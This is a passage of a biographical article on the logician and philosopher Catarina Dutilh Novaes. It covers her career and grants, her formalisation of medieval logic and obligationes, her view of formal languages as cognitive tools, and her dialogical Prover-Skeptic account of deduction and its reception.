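# Catarina Dutilh Novaes: career and work of a logician, historian of logic and argumentation theorist

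## Education, university posts, grants and offices

Catarina Dutilh Novaes, born in São Paulo in 1976, is a Brazilian and Dutch philosopher and a professor at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. Her main fields are the history and philosophy of logic (what makes a conclusion follow from its premises, and how people's answers have changed over the centuries), argumentation theory (how people give one another reasons and respond to them) and social epistemology (how knowledge depends on other people, institutions and power). She started as a specialist in medieval Latin logic and has moved to a new subject with almost every large research grant. She has studied or worked at four Dutch universities.

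### From São Paulo to a Leiden doctorate

Her parents, both professors of medicine, took a long research leave in Paris while she was at secondary school, and she spent two years at a French lycée. She later told Richard Marshall, in an interview for the magazine *3:AM*, that these were probably the most decisive years of her intellectual life. The level was far above what she knew from Brazil, and she had to work very hard to catch up. She liked mathematics and literature best (the literature lessons included a good deal of philosophy, from Montaigne to Rousseau), but people kept telling her that she could not be good at both and had to pick one. Back in São Paulo she finished school and enrolled in philosophy, where she found that she "didn't have to choose after all". By her own account this was luck, because she discovered it only after enrolling.

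According to her CV, Dutilh Novaes completed a bachelor's degree in philosophy at the University of São Paulo in December 1998 and received two one-year undergraduate research grants. The philosophy department followed a French tradition of reading philosophers in their historical setting. In *The human factor* (2019), her inaugural lecture at VU Amsterdam, she credited the department with teaching her the importance of history, which she thinks philosophers in her own analytic tradition tend to underrate.

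She moved to the Netherlands in 1999 for a master's in logic at the University of Amsterdam and finished in October 2000 with a thesis on William of Ockham, the fourteenth-century English philosopher. As an undergraduate she had thought about taking an MBA or starting a business, but writing the thesis changed her mind. She told Marshall that she loved the routine of going to the office to read and write philosophy with a mug of coffee, and thought she would be lucky if someone paid her to do it.

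She took a year to find a doctoral position, which was the only real gap in her career. She was a doctoral candidate at Leiden University from 2001 to 2005. In April 2003 she also received a second master's degree at São Paulo, with a reconstruction of Ockham's theory of supposition (the medieval theory of what a word stands for in a particular sentence). Other scholars first noticed her through her work on *obligationes*, rule-governed medieval disputations in which a respondent must answer consistently with a statement accepted at the start. She dates that breakthrough to 2002.

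Leiden awarded her a doctorate cum laude in January 2006 for *Formalizations après la lettre*, a set of studies in medieval logic and semantics. Her supervisor was the logician Göran Sundholm. In her inaugural lecture, she noted with some pleasure that she can claim Alan Turing as an academic great-grandfather through him. Stephen Read, a historian of logic, came from Scotland as external examiner and later edited *The Cambridge Companion to Medieval Logic* with her.

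### New York, Amsterdam, Groningen and VU Amsterdam

After her doctorate, she went to New York on a fellowship from the Niels Stensen Foundation, first at Fordham University and then at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. In Merlijn Olnon's interview *Filosofie kan behoorlijk subversief zijn* ("Philosophy can be quite subversive", 2026), she recalled this as a two-year break from the Netherlands. In her CV, the fellowship overlaps slightly with her next job, as a postdoctoral researcher back at the University of Amsterdam, which is listed as starting in January 2007.

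That job lasted until 2011 and was funded by a grant from NWO, the Dutch Research Council, for a project on formal languages, which are artificial written notations with explicit rules for forming and transforming expressions. During these years her research took what she calls an "empirical turn". New questions about human thinking led her into psychology and cognitive science, though she relied on other people's experiments rather than running her own. Members of her audiences often told her that the material was very interesting but was not philosophy, and she would answer that she preferred interesting non-philosophy to uninteresting philosophy.

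Dutilh Novaes still had no permanent post when funding for her formal-languages project was running out, and she needed a new project to fund the next few years. She described this to Marshall as "a matter of survival in academia". She proposed a project on deduction, reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. NWO funded it, and in July 2011 she joined the University of Groningen as an assistant professor.

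She held the Groningen post as a Rosalind Franklin Fellow, under a university scheme for women academics. In the University of Groningen's portrait *Catarina Dutilh Novaes*, she called the fellowship a great honour, having worked for years to promote the position of women in philosophy. She became an associate professor in June 2014. Her CV lists her as a full professor from December 2015, but the University of Groningen gave her title in 2017 as *adjunct hoogleraar*, or adjunct professor, in *ERC-beurs voor Catarina Dutilh Novaes*.

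She left Groningen for VU Amsterdam in July 2018. According to her CV, she was an associate professor there for the first six months and became a full professor in January 2019. On 17 May 2019 she gave the inaugural lecture for her University Research Chair, "Reasoning and Argumentation and their History". She has also directed VU's research master's programme in the humanities, where, according to VU Amsterdam, she made more room for interdisciplinary work. She has been an external member of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy since September 2012.

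### The grants

Dutilh Novaes told Olnon that she had been lucky to win funding for large projects, but that she had to change subject every few years because funders want to support groundbreaking research. Her grant record confirms these changes of subject.

| Dates | Project or purpose | Funder | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–1997 | Undergraduate research | CNPq, Brazil's national research council | not stated |
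| 1997–1998 | Undergraduate research | FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation | not stated |
| 2003 | Two months in New York | NWO | €3,000 |
| 2006 | Postdoctoral fellowship in New York | Niels Stensen Foundation | €32,000 |
| 2007–2011 | Philosophical foundations of formal languages in logic | NWO | €208,000 |
| 2008 | Scots Centennial Fellowship | Scots Philosophical Club | €8,000 |
| 2009 | Two small grants | Royal Netherlands Academy; Niels Stensen Foundation | €2,000; €3,500 |
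| 2009 | Travel | not stated | €2,800 |
| 2010 | Small grant | Royal Netherlands Academy | €2,500 |
| 2011–2016, as planned | The Roots of Deduction | NWO (Vidi grant) | €800,000 |
| 2018–2024 | The Social Epistemology of Argumentation | European Research Council | €1.7 million |
| 2026–2030 | Technological Niche Disruptions, with VU colleagues | NWO | not stated |

For the deduction project, Dutilh Novaes returned to an idea from her doctoral years, that medieval disputations should be read as games between two speakers, and extended it into a view of logic as a whole. She was prompted partly by Mathieu Marion and Benoît Castelnérac's work on ancient Greek logic, which, to her amusement, had taken inspiration from her papers on *obligationes*.

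Sources differ on when her Vidi grant, an NWO grant for mid-career researchers, ended. Her CV and the Groningen announcement both have 2016, and she told Marshall the same while the project was still running. In NIAS's profile *Catarina Dutilh Novaes*, written much later, she dates the grant 2011–2018. Nobody explains the difference. She left Groningen in 2018, so the later date may cover work that continued after the planned term.

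She has held one European Research Council (ERC) grant, a Consolidator Grant, which pays for a researcher to build up an independent team. She wrote the application in late 2016 as a fellow of the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS), and it succeeded at the first attempt. She was still at Groningen when Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reported the award in *Philosophers Win ERC Consolidator Grants (updated)* (2017). The project then ran at VU Amsterdam, so CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists an Amsterdam host.

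The project *The Social Epistemology of Argumentation* was due to run for five years, from 2018 to 2023. Its page at VU Amsterdam lists a postdoctoral researcher, Hein Duijf, and two doctoral students. On her website, Dutilh Novaes now gives 2024 as the end date.

She also served on NWO's Vidi selection committee in 2013 and 2014, while she held a Vidi grant herself, and in 2019 she joined the committee for the Vici, NWO's grant for senior researchers.

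### Arché and the journals

From 2019 to 2024 Dutilh Novaes was a Professorial Fellow at Arché, a philosophy research centre at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. Some web pages still list the fellowship as current, but she describes it as finished on her own site. She had been giving talks at St Andrews since 2004 and had spent part of 2008 there as a Scots Centennial Fellow.

A professorial fellowship is a part-time appointment for a senior scholar who keeps a chair elsewhere. *St. Andrews Appoints Five Professorial Fellows* (Daily Nous, 2019) reported that Dutilh Novaes would spend six weeks a year in residence, contributing to research projects. The University of St Andrews' advertisement for a later round, *Professorial Fellow in Philosophy* (2025), specifies the same six weeks and an average of one day's work a week over four years. Fellows pursue their own research programme,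 attend the weekly seminars while in residence, supervise doctoral students, advise colleagues on their research and apply for external funding. They receive £15,000 a year for travel and living costs in St Andrews. Her contract may have differed in other details.

Her most prominent editorial post was at *Synthese*, a large journal of epistemology, methodology and philosophy of science, where she was one of the editors-in-chief from January 2017 to 2020. The editors-in-chief decided journal policy and were supposed to see papers even after a guest editor had judged them, as an episode from a year before she joined shows. In January 2016 the three editors-in-chief of the time apologised for an article in a special issue and stopped taking on new special issues. They explained in a statement, which Daily Nous published as *Statement from Synthese Editors / Moratorium on Special Issues* (2016),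 that through human error the paper had not reached them after the guest editor entered a recommendation.

Before *Synthese*, she held editorial roles at the journals *The Review of Symbolic Logic* (2012–2015), *Ergo* (2013–2015) and, for most of 2016, *Thought*. More recently she has been an associate editor of *Analysis*, according to VU Amsterdam's profile *Catarina Dutilh Novaes*.

### The academy, the presidency and the work on colonialism

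The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Dutilh Novaes in 2022, a few weeks before VU Amsterdam announced that she had also won that year's Lakatos Award for *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*. The Academy has about six hundred members, elected for life for their scientific achievements. In its announcement, VU Amsterdam praised the way she connects separate fields and mentioned her research's relevance to public debates about vaccination, gender and race. She described the membership as a responsibility and said that scholars should produce knowledge and also intervene in societal issues "when appropriate".

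Dutilh Novaes sat on the steering committee of the European Society for Analytic Philosophy from 2014 to 2021 and is President of the European Philosophy of Science Association for 2025–2029. She is also a research associate of the African Institute for Epistemology and Philosophy of Science at the University of Johannesburg.

She returned to NIAS in September 2026 as its Distinguished NIAS-Lorentz Fellow, a position she holds until January 2027. NIAS awards this fellowship each year to a leading researcher who works across the humanities, the social sciences and the natural sciences, and it includes a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. In her project, "Towards a counter-colonial epistemology and philosophy of science", she asks how colonialism still influences the theories and practices of science, and how scientists and philosophers might counter that influence from within.

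The project starts from the observation that many of today's scientific institutions and practices took shape while European states were building their empires, which also relied on science. Dutilh Novaes gave Olnon the examples of cartography and tropical medicine, which directly served colonial ventures, and of pseudoscientific arguments for racial superiority. Postcolonial and decolonial theorists have studied this legacy for decades. But according to the project description at NIAS, their work has had limited effect on the daily practice of science, and philosophers of science have not fully absorbed it.

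She wants to approach the problem with tools from feminist epistemology and philosophy of science. The hard part is reforming scientific practices "from within". A critic might hold that some scientific methods are so tied to colonial assumptions that reform cannot fix them. The project description allows for that answer, since the question of whether scientists can reform their practices comes before the question of how.

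Colonialism is a fairly new research topic for her. She told Olnon that it interests her partly because she grew up in a former colony and has spent nearly all her adult life in a country that once held colonies. She had already written on a related subject in a 2024 chapter with the doctoral candidate Solmu Anttila, which discusses the Brazilian educational thinker Paulo Freire at length.

In VU Amsterdam's interview *Catarina Dutilh Novaes ready to decolonise science as NIAS Distinguished Fellow* (2025), she said her long-term aim is to make colonialism a much more prominent topic in analytic philosophy, above all in epistemology and the philosophy of science. She added that five months would not be enough and that she expected resistance, especially where nationalist politics is strong. By November 2026 she had held the Leiden workshop, with participants from Brazil, South Africa, India,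 Mexico, Chile, Canada and Australia. She hopes it will start an international network.

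## Medieval logic and formal languages: the first books

Dutilh Novaes's first two books both examine what logicians gain by writing in symbols. In the first, she translated medieval theories into modern notation. In the second, she asked why notation helps, given how much ancient and medieval logicians achieved without it.

### Putting medieval logic into symbols

Dutilh Novaes (2006), in *Formalizations après la lettre*, her Leiden dissertation, asked in what sense medieval logic counts as logic by modern standards. Astronomers can recognise Copernicus as a predecessor because he studied planets and stars, as they do. Logicians have no such obvious common object. Their medieval predecessors treated logic as part of the study of language, and today it belongs to mathematics. The book that followed, *Formalizing Medieval Logical Theories* (2007), has the same three subjects as the dissertation:

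- Supposition varies from sentence to sentence: "human" stands for people in "A human is running", for a species in "Human is a species" and for a word in "Human is a noun".
- Consequence is the relation between premises and whatever follows from them.
- *Obligationes* are the disputations that test whether a respondent can keep his answers consistent.

Dutilh Novaes divided formalisation into three tasks, which a logician can combine: arranging a theory as starting principles plus rules for deriving the rest, replacing its words with symbols, and restating its ideas within an existing formal theory. People usually take "formalising" to mean the second task, but in her own formalising she found that the choice of symbols mattered less than working out what the medieval theory was about.

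In her chapter on John Buridan, a fourteenth-century Paris logician, Dutilh Novaes formalized part of his theory of supposition. "There is a book that every student has read" implies "Every student has read some book", but not the reverse. Buridan explained such differences by the kind of supposition each term has. Elizabeth Karger, a historian of logic, had already worked out from the form of the sentences which patterns imply which. Dutilh Novaes turned Buridan's definitions into conditions on models (here, a set of students, a set of books and a record of who has read what). She then proved that every model that makes the first sentence true also makes the second true, and did the same for the other patterns. Karger's results therefore agree with Buridan's definitions, and a modern reader can check the proofs line by line. Dutilh Novaes acknowledged that she had no satisfactory account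 of negation.

The main risk is reading modern ideas into old texts, which she calls "misprojection". She thought the common comparison between supposition theory and modern theories of reference, which explain how words pick out things in the world, did more harm than good. On her reading, William of Ockham's rules generate the different meanings a sentence can carry, almost mechanically, so she called the theory an "algorithmic hermeneutics". She knew that this was also a modern comparison. She argued that a twenty-first-century philosopher cannot simply set aside modern concepts, and that an account purely in medieval terms would teach modern readers little even if someone could write it. To guard against misprojection, she looked for the differences between the two traditions as carefully as the similarities.

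She pushed the comparison furthest with Buridan's account of truth. He held that only individual spoken or written sentences are true or false, which leads to odd cases such as "No sentence is negative." This describes a possible situation, since a world could contain only affirmative sentences, but nobody can say it truly, because it is itself negative. Philosophers now handle such cases with two-dimensional semantics, which separates the situation in which someone utters a sentence from the situation the sentence describes. Dutilh Novaes concluded that Buridan was one of the first to practise it. He certainly faced the same problem, but it is less clear that he practised the later theory. She conceded that her reconstruction relies on a distinction he was unaware of, between a person's act of drawing a conclusion and the general relation of consequence.

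She also used the medieval material to test a modern definition of formality. Some logicians call a notion formal only if swapping the objects under discussion for one another does not affect it. "All" passes this test and "is a bishop" fails it. Dutilh Novaes agreed that logic has to be formal, but argued that this test is too narrow, because some medieval theories that fail it are obviously logic.

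Few people combined history and formal work in this way. In her *Review of T. Parsons' Articulating Medieval Logic*, Dutilh Novaes (2014) placed scholars of medieval logic on a spectrum from editors of Latin texts to users of formal methods. Her own first book belongs somewhere in the middle.

### An *obligatio*, move by move

The best-known rules for *obligationes* come from Walter Burley, an English logician who wrote his treatise around 1302. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* sets them out. An opponent puts forward statements one at a time, starting with one that is usually false, and the respondent must grant, deny or doubt each one. He must grant the opening statement whenever it comes up again. He must also grant anything that follows from it together with his earlier answers, and deny anything that conflicts with them. If a new statement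 neither follows nor conflicts, it is "irrelevant", and he answers according to what he knows about the world.

Suppose that the respondent is a student in Oxford and not a bishop.

1. The opponent opens with "You are in Rome". This is false but could be true, so the respondent accepts it.
2. The opponent offers "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop". This does not follow from the opening statement, since a person can be in Rome without being a bishop. It does not conflict with it either, since a bishop can be in Rome. The statement is therefore irrelevant, and the respondent must consult the facts. He is not in Rome, so it is true, and he grants it.
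3. The opponent offers "You are a bishop". The respondent has accepted that he is in Rome, which rules out the first half of the statement he has just granted and leaves only the second half. "You are a bishop" now follows from his answers, and he must grant it.

The trick works for almost any false statement, since the statement only has to be compatible with the opening one. The opponent then proposes "Either the opening statement is false or this one is true". Burley included this among his useful rules.

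The respondent's answers depend on the order of the opponent's statements. If the opponent offers "You are a bishop" straight after the opening, the respondent denies it because it is irrelevant and false. He must then also deny "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", because it conflicts with what he has already said. If the two statements came in the reverse order, he would grant both, and his answers would still be consistent.

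This pattern is the main support for Dutilh Novaes's interpretation. *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (2005) argues that the internal aim of the practice was to keep one's answers consistent, whatever outside purposes it also served. Dutilh Novaes described it as a game that the respondent loses if he concedes a contradictory set of statements, and that the opponent loses if the respondent stays consistent until time runs out.

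A respondent who follows Burley's rules perfectly can always avoid contradiction, because either a new statement or its denial can be added to a consistent set without making it inconsistent. It is hard, though, to notice every logical connection and remember every answer. In *Obligations and Disputations*, Read (2009) quoted an anonymous medieval treatise that compares a good respondent to a liar, who needs a good memory. Read took this as evidence that the disputations were training exercises. That is compatible with Dutilh Novaes's reading, since a game can have one aim for its players and another for their teachers. But Read also pointed out that no record of an actual disputation survives, so historians have to infer the practice from books of rules.

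### Rival readings and the trouble with Swyneshed

The Rome example also counts against an older interpretation by Paul Spade, a historian of medieval philosophy, who had suggested that *obligationes* explored what would be the case if the opening statement were true. A trip to Rome would not make the student a bishop, but Burley's rules force him to say that he is one, so his answers cannot be describing what would be true. Richard Kilvington, a fourteenth-century logician, objected to Burley's approach for this reason, and wanted the respondent to answer as he would if he really were in Rome. Spade later withdrew his proposal after criticism from Eleonore Stump, who thought the disputations served to analyse paradoxes. Dutilh Novaes answered that paradoxes, which are especially hard to answer consistently because they seem to imply their own denial, were the hardest test of a player's skill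 rather than the purpose of the game.

The consistency reading fits less well with the theory of Roger Swyneshed, who wrote on *obligationes* in the early 1330s. He judged every statement against the opening one alone and ignored the earlier answers. In the Rome example, his respondent grants "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", because it is irrelevant and true, and then denies "You are a bishop", because it is irrelevant and false. The respondent has accepted an "or" statement while rejecting both its halves. Swyneshed saw this result and accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that consistency "may not be exactly the right word" for what *obligationes* in general were about, and suggests that they aimed at a dynamic understanding of logical relations.

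Dutilh Novaes had already tested the game hypothesis on Swyneshed's rules in *Roger Swyneshed's obligationes* (2006), where she proposed that his was a game of recognising inferences. In her reconstruction, the respondent's task is to see what follows from the opening statement, and the order of the statements makes no difference, which makes "dynamic" an odd word for Swyneshed's version. Her reading keeps the idea that *obligationes* were games but gives up the idea that they all had the same aim. Consistency remains a good description of Burley's version, which was the mainstream one by the end of the century.

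By 2011 she had also found that comparing the disputations to games did not explain what it means to be obliged to a statement. She then broadened her interpretation and treated *obligationes* as a theory of how people manage the commitments they take on in a discussion.

She returned to the subject in *The Cambridge Companion to Medieval Logic* (2016), a 450-page survey of Latin and Arabic logic that she edited with Read. In its last chapter, *Obligationes* (2016), Dutilh Novaes and Uckelman present the disputations as a contest between players with opposed goals. Reviewing the volume, Bäck found much of it fascinating but thought that beginners would struggle with it because several authors use technical terms without explaining them. He also complained that some of the thematic chapters neglect Arabic logic. For example, he wondered why Dutilh Novaes and Uckelman, who remark on the legal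 flavour of the disputations, did not compare them with Islamic legal debate. The editors' introduction had defended leaving out Arabic formal dialectic, but Bäck was evidently not persuaded.

### Notation as a tool

After her dissertation, Dutilh Novaes moved from using symbols to studying how people use them. In her lecture slides *What is practice-based philosophy of logic*, she took as her model the philosophers of science who start from what scientists do, and so need data on how research happens as well as views on how it should happen. Her case study was the use of formal languages in logic, which became the subject of her second book.

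In *Formal languages in logic*, Dutilh Novaes (2012) argued that precision, the usual explanation for formal languages, is at best part of the story. Gottlob Frege, who created one of the first formal languages in 1879, had complained that ordinary language was too imprecise for his purposes. But Dutilh Novaes told Marshall that Aristotle's *Prior Analytics* and Buridan's *Treatise on Consequences* are as rigorous as modern logic, though neither uses a formal language. Aristotle used letters to stand for terms, but he and Buridan otherwise wrote in controlled versions of Greek and Latin. If they could be precise this way, precision cannot be what distinguishes formal languages.

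Dutilh Novaes granted that their systems, Aristotle's in particular, are simple compared with some modern ones. A defender of Frege could then argue that ordinary language works for small theories but fails for large ones, and would have to explain why. If it fails because people lose track of long sentences, then the advantage of notation is that it helps human minds, which is close to Dutilh Novaes's view.

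She also had a historical reason for doubt. As a historian of logic, she expected to find the origins of formal languages in the logical tradition, but after Aristotle's use of letters she found almost no new notation there for about two thousand years. The decisive steps came from mathematics. Place-value numerals let people calculate by simple routines, algebraic notation took shape in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Leibniz, Boole and Frege then brought similar ideas into logic. At each stage, the new notation made a task easier.

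She therefore treats formal languages as cognitive artefacts, human-made tools that change how people think. Writing is essential to this because people can look at a written formula and rearrange it. Someone who solves 3x + 5 = 20 will often "move" the 5 to the other side of the equals sign and change its sign, as if it were a physical object. Dutilh Novaes took this idea from the cognitive scientist David Landy. In *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?* (2007), Landy and Robert Goldstone asked people to judge whether algebraic equations were valid, and varied features of the layout that have no mathematical meaning, such as the spacing between symbols. The layout suggested the correct order of operations in some equations and a wrong one in others. People judged more accurately when the layout matched the mathematics, so they were relying partly on visual perception even when reasoning with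 abstract symbols.

The second part of her case concerns people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured this in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983). They gave people short arguments and varied separately whether the conclusion followed and whether it was believable. Participants accepted about 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but about 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Dutilh Novaes regards such habits as reliable in most of life but troublesome in science, where researchers need to know what follows from assumptions they may not share. Formal languages can compensate because a person who manipulates letters by rule has no conclusion to believe or disbelieve until the end.

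Her claim is plausible, but neither experiment tests it directly. Landy and Goldstone showed that people process notation visually and that a bad layout can mislead them. Evans and his colleagues showed that beliefs interfere with reasoning in words. To confirm the claim, someone would have to show that people who work in a formal language are less prone to this bias. It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on a complete formal language, since Aristotle already removed the content from arguments by using letters in place of terms.

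Marshall raised a different objection, asking whether she could claim both that formal languages are a product of history and that they suit human brains. The first claim implies that they might never have existed, or might have taken another form, while the second implies that biology constrains them. She agreed that there was a tension, and located it in human thinking itself. In her view, biology leaves many paths open, and historical accidents determine which ones people take. Her main example is writing, which people everywhere can learn but which was hardly inevitable. It arose independently in only three places, beginning as a bookkeeping tool once farming societies had surpluses to record. She said cheerfully that theorists who think she gives such accidents too much weight "are wrong!"

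Her emphasis on sight raises the question of how blind mathematicians work, since they do not use notation as sighted colleagues do, and she has also written about this. A section of the book covers the drawbacks of formal languages, which, like any tool, can malfunction or be wrong for the job. In her view, the debate had split between followers of Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap, who expected almost everything from formal methods, and heirs of ordinary language philosophy, who thought them misguided from the start. She wanted a more balanced view of what formal methods can and cannot do.

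## Deduction as dialogue and argumentation as exchange

Dutilh Novaes's next two projects were about how people argue with one another. In "The Roots of Deduction", she argued that even a proof by someone working alone is a kind of conversation. In "The Social Epistemology of Argumentation", she asked what has to happen before people will consider each other's arguments.

### Why deduction needs explaining

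If all dogs are animals and Fido is a dog, then Fido is an animal. This inference is uncontroversial, but Dutilh Novaes argued in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020) that philosophers still could not explain deductive reasoning. Psychologists have found since the 1960s that people do badly on deductive tasks, though many philosophers assume that everybody reasons deductively. In daily life, people draw conclusions that they are ready to withdraw when they learn more. Deduction is common mainly in mathematics, heavily mathematical fields and philosophy. It also seems to produce nothing new, since the premises in some sense already contain the conclusion. It is therefore unclear why people started reasoning this way.

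She wanted to explain three features of deduction: true premises guarantee a true conclusion, the argument moves in steps that people can follow, and the reasoner ignores whether the premises are believable. She left out logical form, which many logicians consider essential. In her view, patterns such as "All A are B, x is an A, so x is a B" help people spot valid arguments but do not make them valid.

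### Prover and Skeptic

Dutilh Novaes argues that a deductive argument corresponds to a dialogue between two fictitious characters. Prover wants to establish a conclusion, and Skeptic checks every step and is hard to convince.

In the Fido example, Prover asks Skeptic to grant that all dogs are animals and that Fido is a dog. Skeptic grants both. Prover concludes that Fido is an animal, and Skeptic looks for a counterexample, a situation in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. If Fido is a disguised robot, he is not an animal, but he is not a dog either, so the second premise is false. If some dogs are not animals, the first premise is false. Skeptic has run out of possibilities and must accept the conclusion.

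This is how she accounts for necessity. If Prover had argued that most dogs bark and that Fido therefore barks, Skeptic could have answered that Fido may be a dog that doesn't bark. The argument is good enough for most purposes, but it fails against an opponent who may raise any possibility, however far-fetched. Only an argument with no counterexamples is safe from such an opponent. New information cannot overturn it either, because its conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are true, whatever else is true there.

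Skeptic may also ask why a step follows. Dutilh Novaes imagines someone who states the axioms of arithmetic and then, in a single step, concludes Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians tried to prove for centuries before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. She thinks nobody would accept this as a proof, even though nobody could offer a counterexample. Skeptic would keep asking for explanations until Prover had filled in the steps. How many steps Prover needs depends on the audience, and a textbook for students includes many steps that a journal for professionals leaves out.

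Her example for the third feature is the argument that if every cow is blue and anything blue consists of stone, then every cow consists of stone. She expects most high-school students to be mildly indignant when told that this is a valid deduction. But Skeptic cannot object that cows are not blue, because a counterexample has to be a situation in which the premises are true. Mendonça (2021) explained in a review for the journal *Manuscrito* that to look for one, Skeptic has to take Prover's place and assume the premises for the sake of the argument. Prover need not believe them either, just as mathematicians often work out what would follow from a conjecture before anyone has proved it.

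In the twentieth century, the philosophers Paul Lorenzen and Jaakko Hintikka each developed an account of logic as a game in which one player defends a statement and the other attacks it. Dutilh Novaes objected that they never properly explained why anyone would want to play. According to the publisher's summary of a chapter in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, her own model owes most to Imre Lakatos, who described mathematics as advancing through attempted proofs and refutations. She changed his model in several ways.

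In her version, both players want to know whether the argument holds, and Skeptic does not win when Prover fails. Skeptic is willing to be convinced, but not easily. French calls such dialogues "semi-adversarial" in *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*. Deduction has to be watertight because the players are in conflict, and clear because they also cooperate.

The model also offers a way to resolve an old dispute among logicians. Some define a valid argument as one that people can build from approved steps, and others as one with no counterexample. Dutilh Novaes thinks each side is describing a different part of Skeptic's job.

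### The built-in opponent

Dutilh Novaes explains the lack of a second speaker in most published proofs with the "built-in opponent" hypothesis, that a lone reasoner has internalised Skeptic's role. She told Marshall that she took the idea of internalisation from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children first learn many mental skills in exchanges with other people and later use them silently on their own. Similarly, a mathematician working alone anticipates the objections a critical colleague would raise, and answers them in the proof without stating them.

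The hypothesis is hard to test by looking at proofs. A proof that answers objections openly fits it, but so does one that mentions none, since the author may have dealt with them beforehand. Dutilh Novaes therefore looked for support in history, psychology and the working habits of mathematicians.

### Evidence from Athens, Uzbekistan and mathematics

Her historical argument begins in ancient Greece, where Athenian citizens had to persuade one another in public debate and mathematicians also worked through dialogue, as Plato's *Meno* illustrates. She argues that the best argument in such a culture was one that no opponent could defeat, and that this became the standard for deduction. She finds traces of dialogue in Aristotle's definition of a syllogism and in medieval disputations such as *obligationes*. Later logicians gradually stopped considering the second speaker, and by the time of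 Immanuel Kant and George Boole, logic had become a theory of the laws of thought.

She also compared Greece with ancient India and China, where thinkers generally did not require a conclusion to follow necessarily from its premises. According to Mendonça, she attributes this to those societies encouraging adversarial argument less than Greece did. Classical Indian philosophers held formal debates too, though, so if she is right, the difference must lie in the criteria for winning a debate.

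Even a convincing history would show only where deduction came from, since something that began as a dialogue could have turned into something else. Dutilh Novaes responds to this problem with a method she calls "conceptual genealogy". Stovall's *Deduction as a dialogical device* describes it as the idea that a concept gains new layers of meaning over time while keeping traces of the old ones. She therefore has to show that the dialogue still matters today, and much of the last part of her book is about this.

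Some of Dutilh Novaes's psychological evidence comes from interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria carried out in the 1930s with peasants in Uzbekistan who had never been to school. An interviewer told one of them that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there were. The peasant protested that he could not say because he had never seen them. When the interviewer asked him to go by the words alone, he gave the same answer.

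Educated people also find it hard to ignore what they believe, as the experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard showed. Dutilh Novaes adds that people in such experiments still accept valid arguments more often than invalid ones when the conclusions are equally believable.

These findings support Dutilh Novaes's claim that deduction is a skill people have to learn, but they do not show that people learn it through dialogue. Research on groups is more relevant, because people solve logical problems much better when they can discuss them. But a group might do better just because it is more likely to contain someone who sees the answer. The improvement would support her explanation only if it came from members challenging one another's reasoning.

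Her strongest evidence may be from mathematics, where the two characters have real counterparts. She developed this point in the book's last chapter and again in *A Dialogical Account of Proofs in Mathematical Practice* (2023), a seminar at the Collège de France in Paris. Authors of proofs act as Prover, while referees and critical colleagues act as Skeptic. In the abstract of the talk, she listed four case studies:

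- the reception of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems
- Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem
- a failed proof that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent
- Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory

Wiles's case fits the model well. A referee's questions exposed a gap in the first version of his proof, and he needed about a year to repair it. A defender of the traditional view could reply that the gap was there whether or not anyone asked about it, and that the dialogue only helped people find it. Dutilh Novaes is more interested in what deduction does for people than in what it is in the abstract, so she would probably not see this as a serious objection.

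### The Lakatos Award and the reviews

The book won the 2022 Lakatos Award, a £10,000 prize for a book in the philosophy of science. The London School of Economics (LSE) organises the award in memory of Lakatos, whose model she had adapted. In LSE's *Catarina Dutilh Novaes wins the 2022 Lakatos Award* (2022), the anonymous selectors called the book a "masterwork" and praised its learning, originality and relevance to science as well as logic. They also described deduction, on her account, as collaborative rather than competitive. This leaves out half of her model, in which Skeptic's determined resistance explains necessity. She gave the prize lecture at LSE in May 2023.

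Reviewers were mostly enthusiastic about the book. Greg Restall, in the journal *Mind*, called it required reading well beyond the history and philosophy of logic. Larson told teachers of legal writing that it was essential for understanding their own disputes about whether deduction is central to the law. The philosopher Robert Brandom called it "both original and important" in *The Pragmatist Roots and Some Expressivist Extensions*. He had more reason to object, because he holds that words get their meaning from their role in inference, while Dutilh Novaes denies that ordinary conversation rests on a hidden logical structure.

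The sharpest criticism came from Jaroslav Peregrin (2022), in the journal *Organon F*, and concerned her treatment of Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. These two cognitive scientists also think that reasoning began between people. In their theory, humans evolved to be good at defending their own views and finding flaws in other people's. Dutilh Novaes disagrees with them about the role of evolution, and regards deduction as a "cognitive gadget", the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's term for a mental skill that people acquire from their culture, such as reading.

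Peregrin thought Dutilh Novaes had misread her rivals. She presents them as claiming that humans evolved to seek the truth together through argument, but he reads them as claiming only that humans evolved to defend their own side and attack the other, with truth-seeking as a by-product. If he is right, the two theories are closer than she admits, because neither treats deduction as an evolutionary adaptation. This criticism doesn't undermine her main thesis, and Peregrin found her case for it quite persuasive.

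Mendonça questioned Dutilh Novaes's view that deduction gives people no new information. He accepted that people learn nothing new about an argument's subject matter, such as dogs or cows, from its being valid, but argued that someone who discovers that it is valid learns how the statements are connected. People need this information to keep track of what they have committed themselves to. Dutilh Novaes could accept this without changing much of her account, since Skeptic learns how the statements are connected from a successful proof.

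Stovall's review was almost entirely favourable, but he noted that the book leaves room for dialogical accounts of other kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning from evidence to the best explanation. Scientists and lawyers also face critics, so her theory cannot distinguish deduction by dialogue alone. The difference would have to lie in Skeptic's unusually strict rules, under which a single remote possibility can defeat an argument.

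### Why good arguments fail

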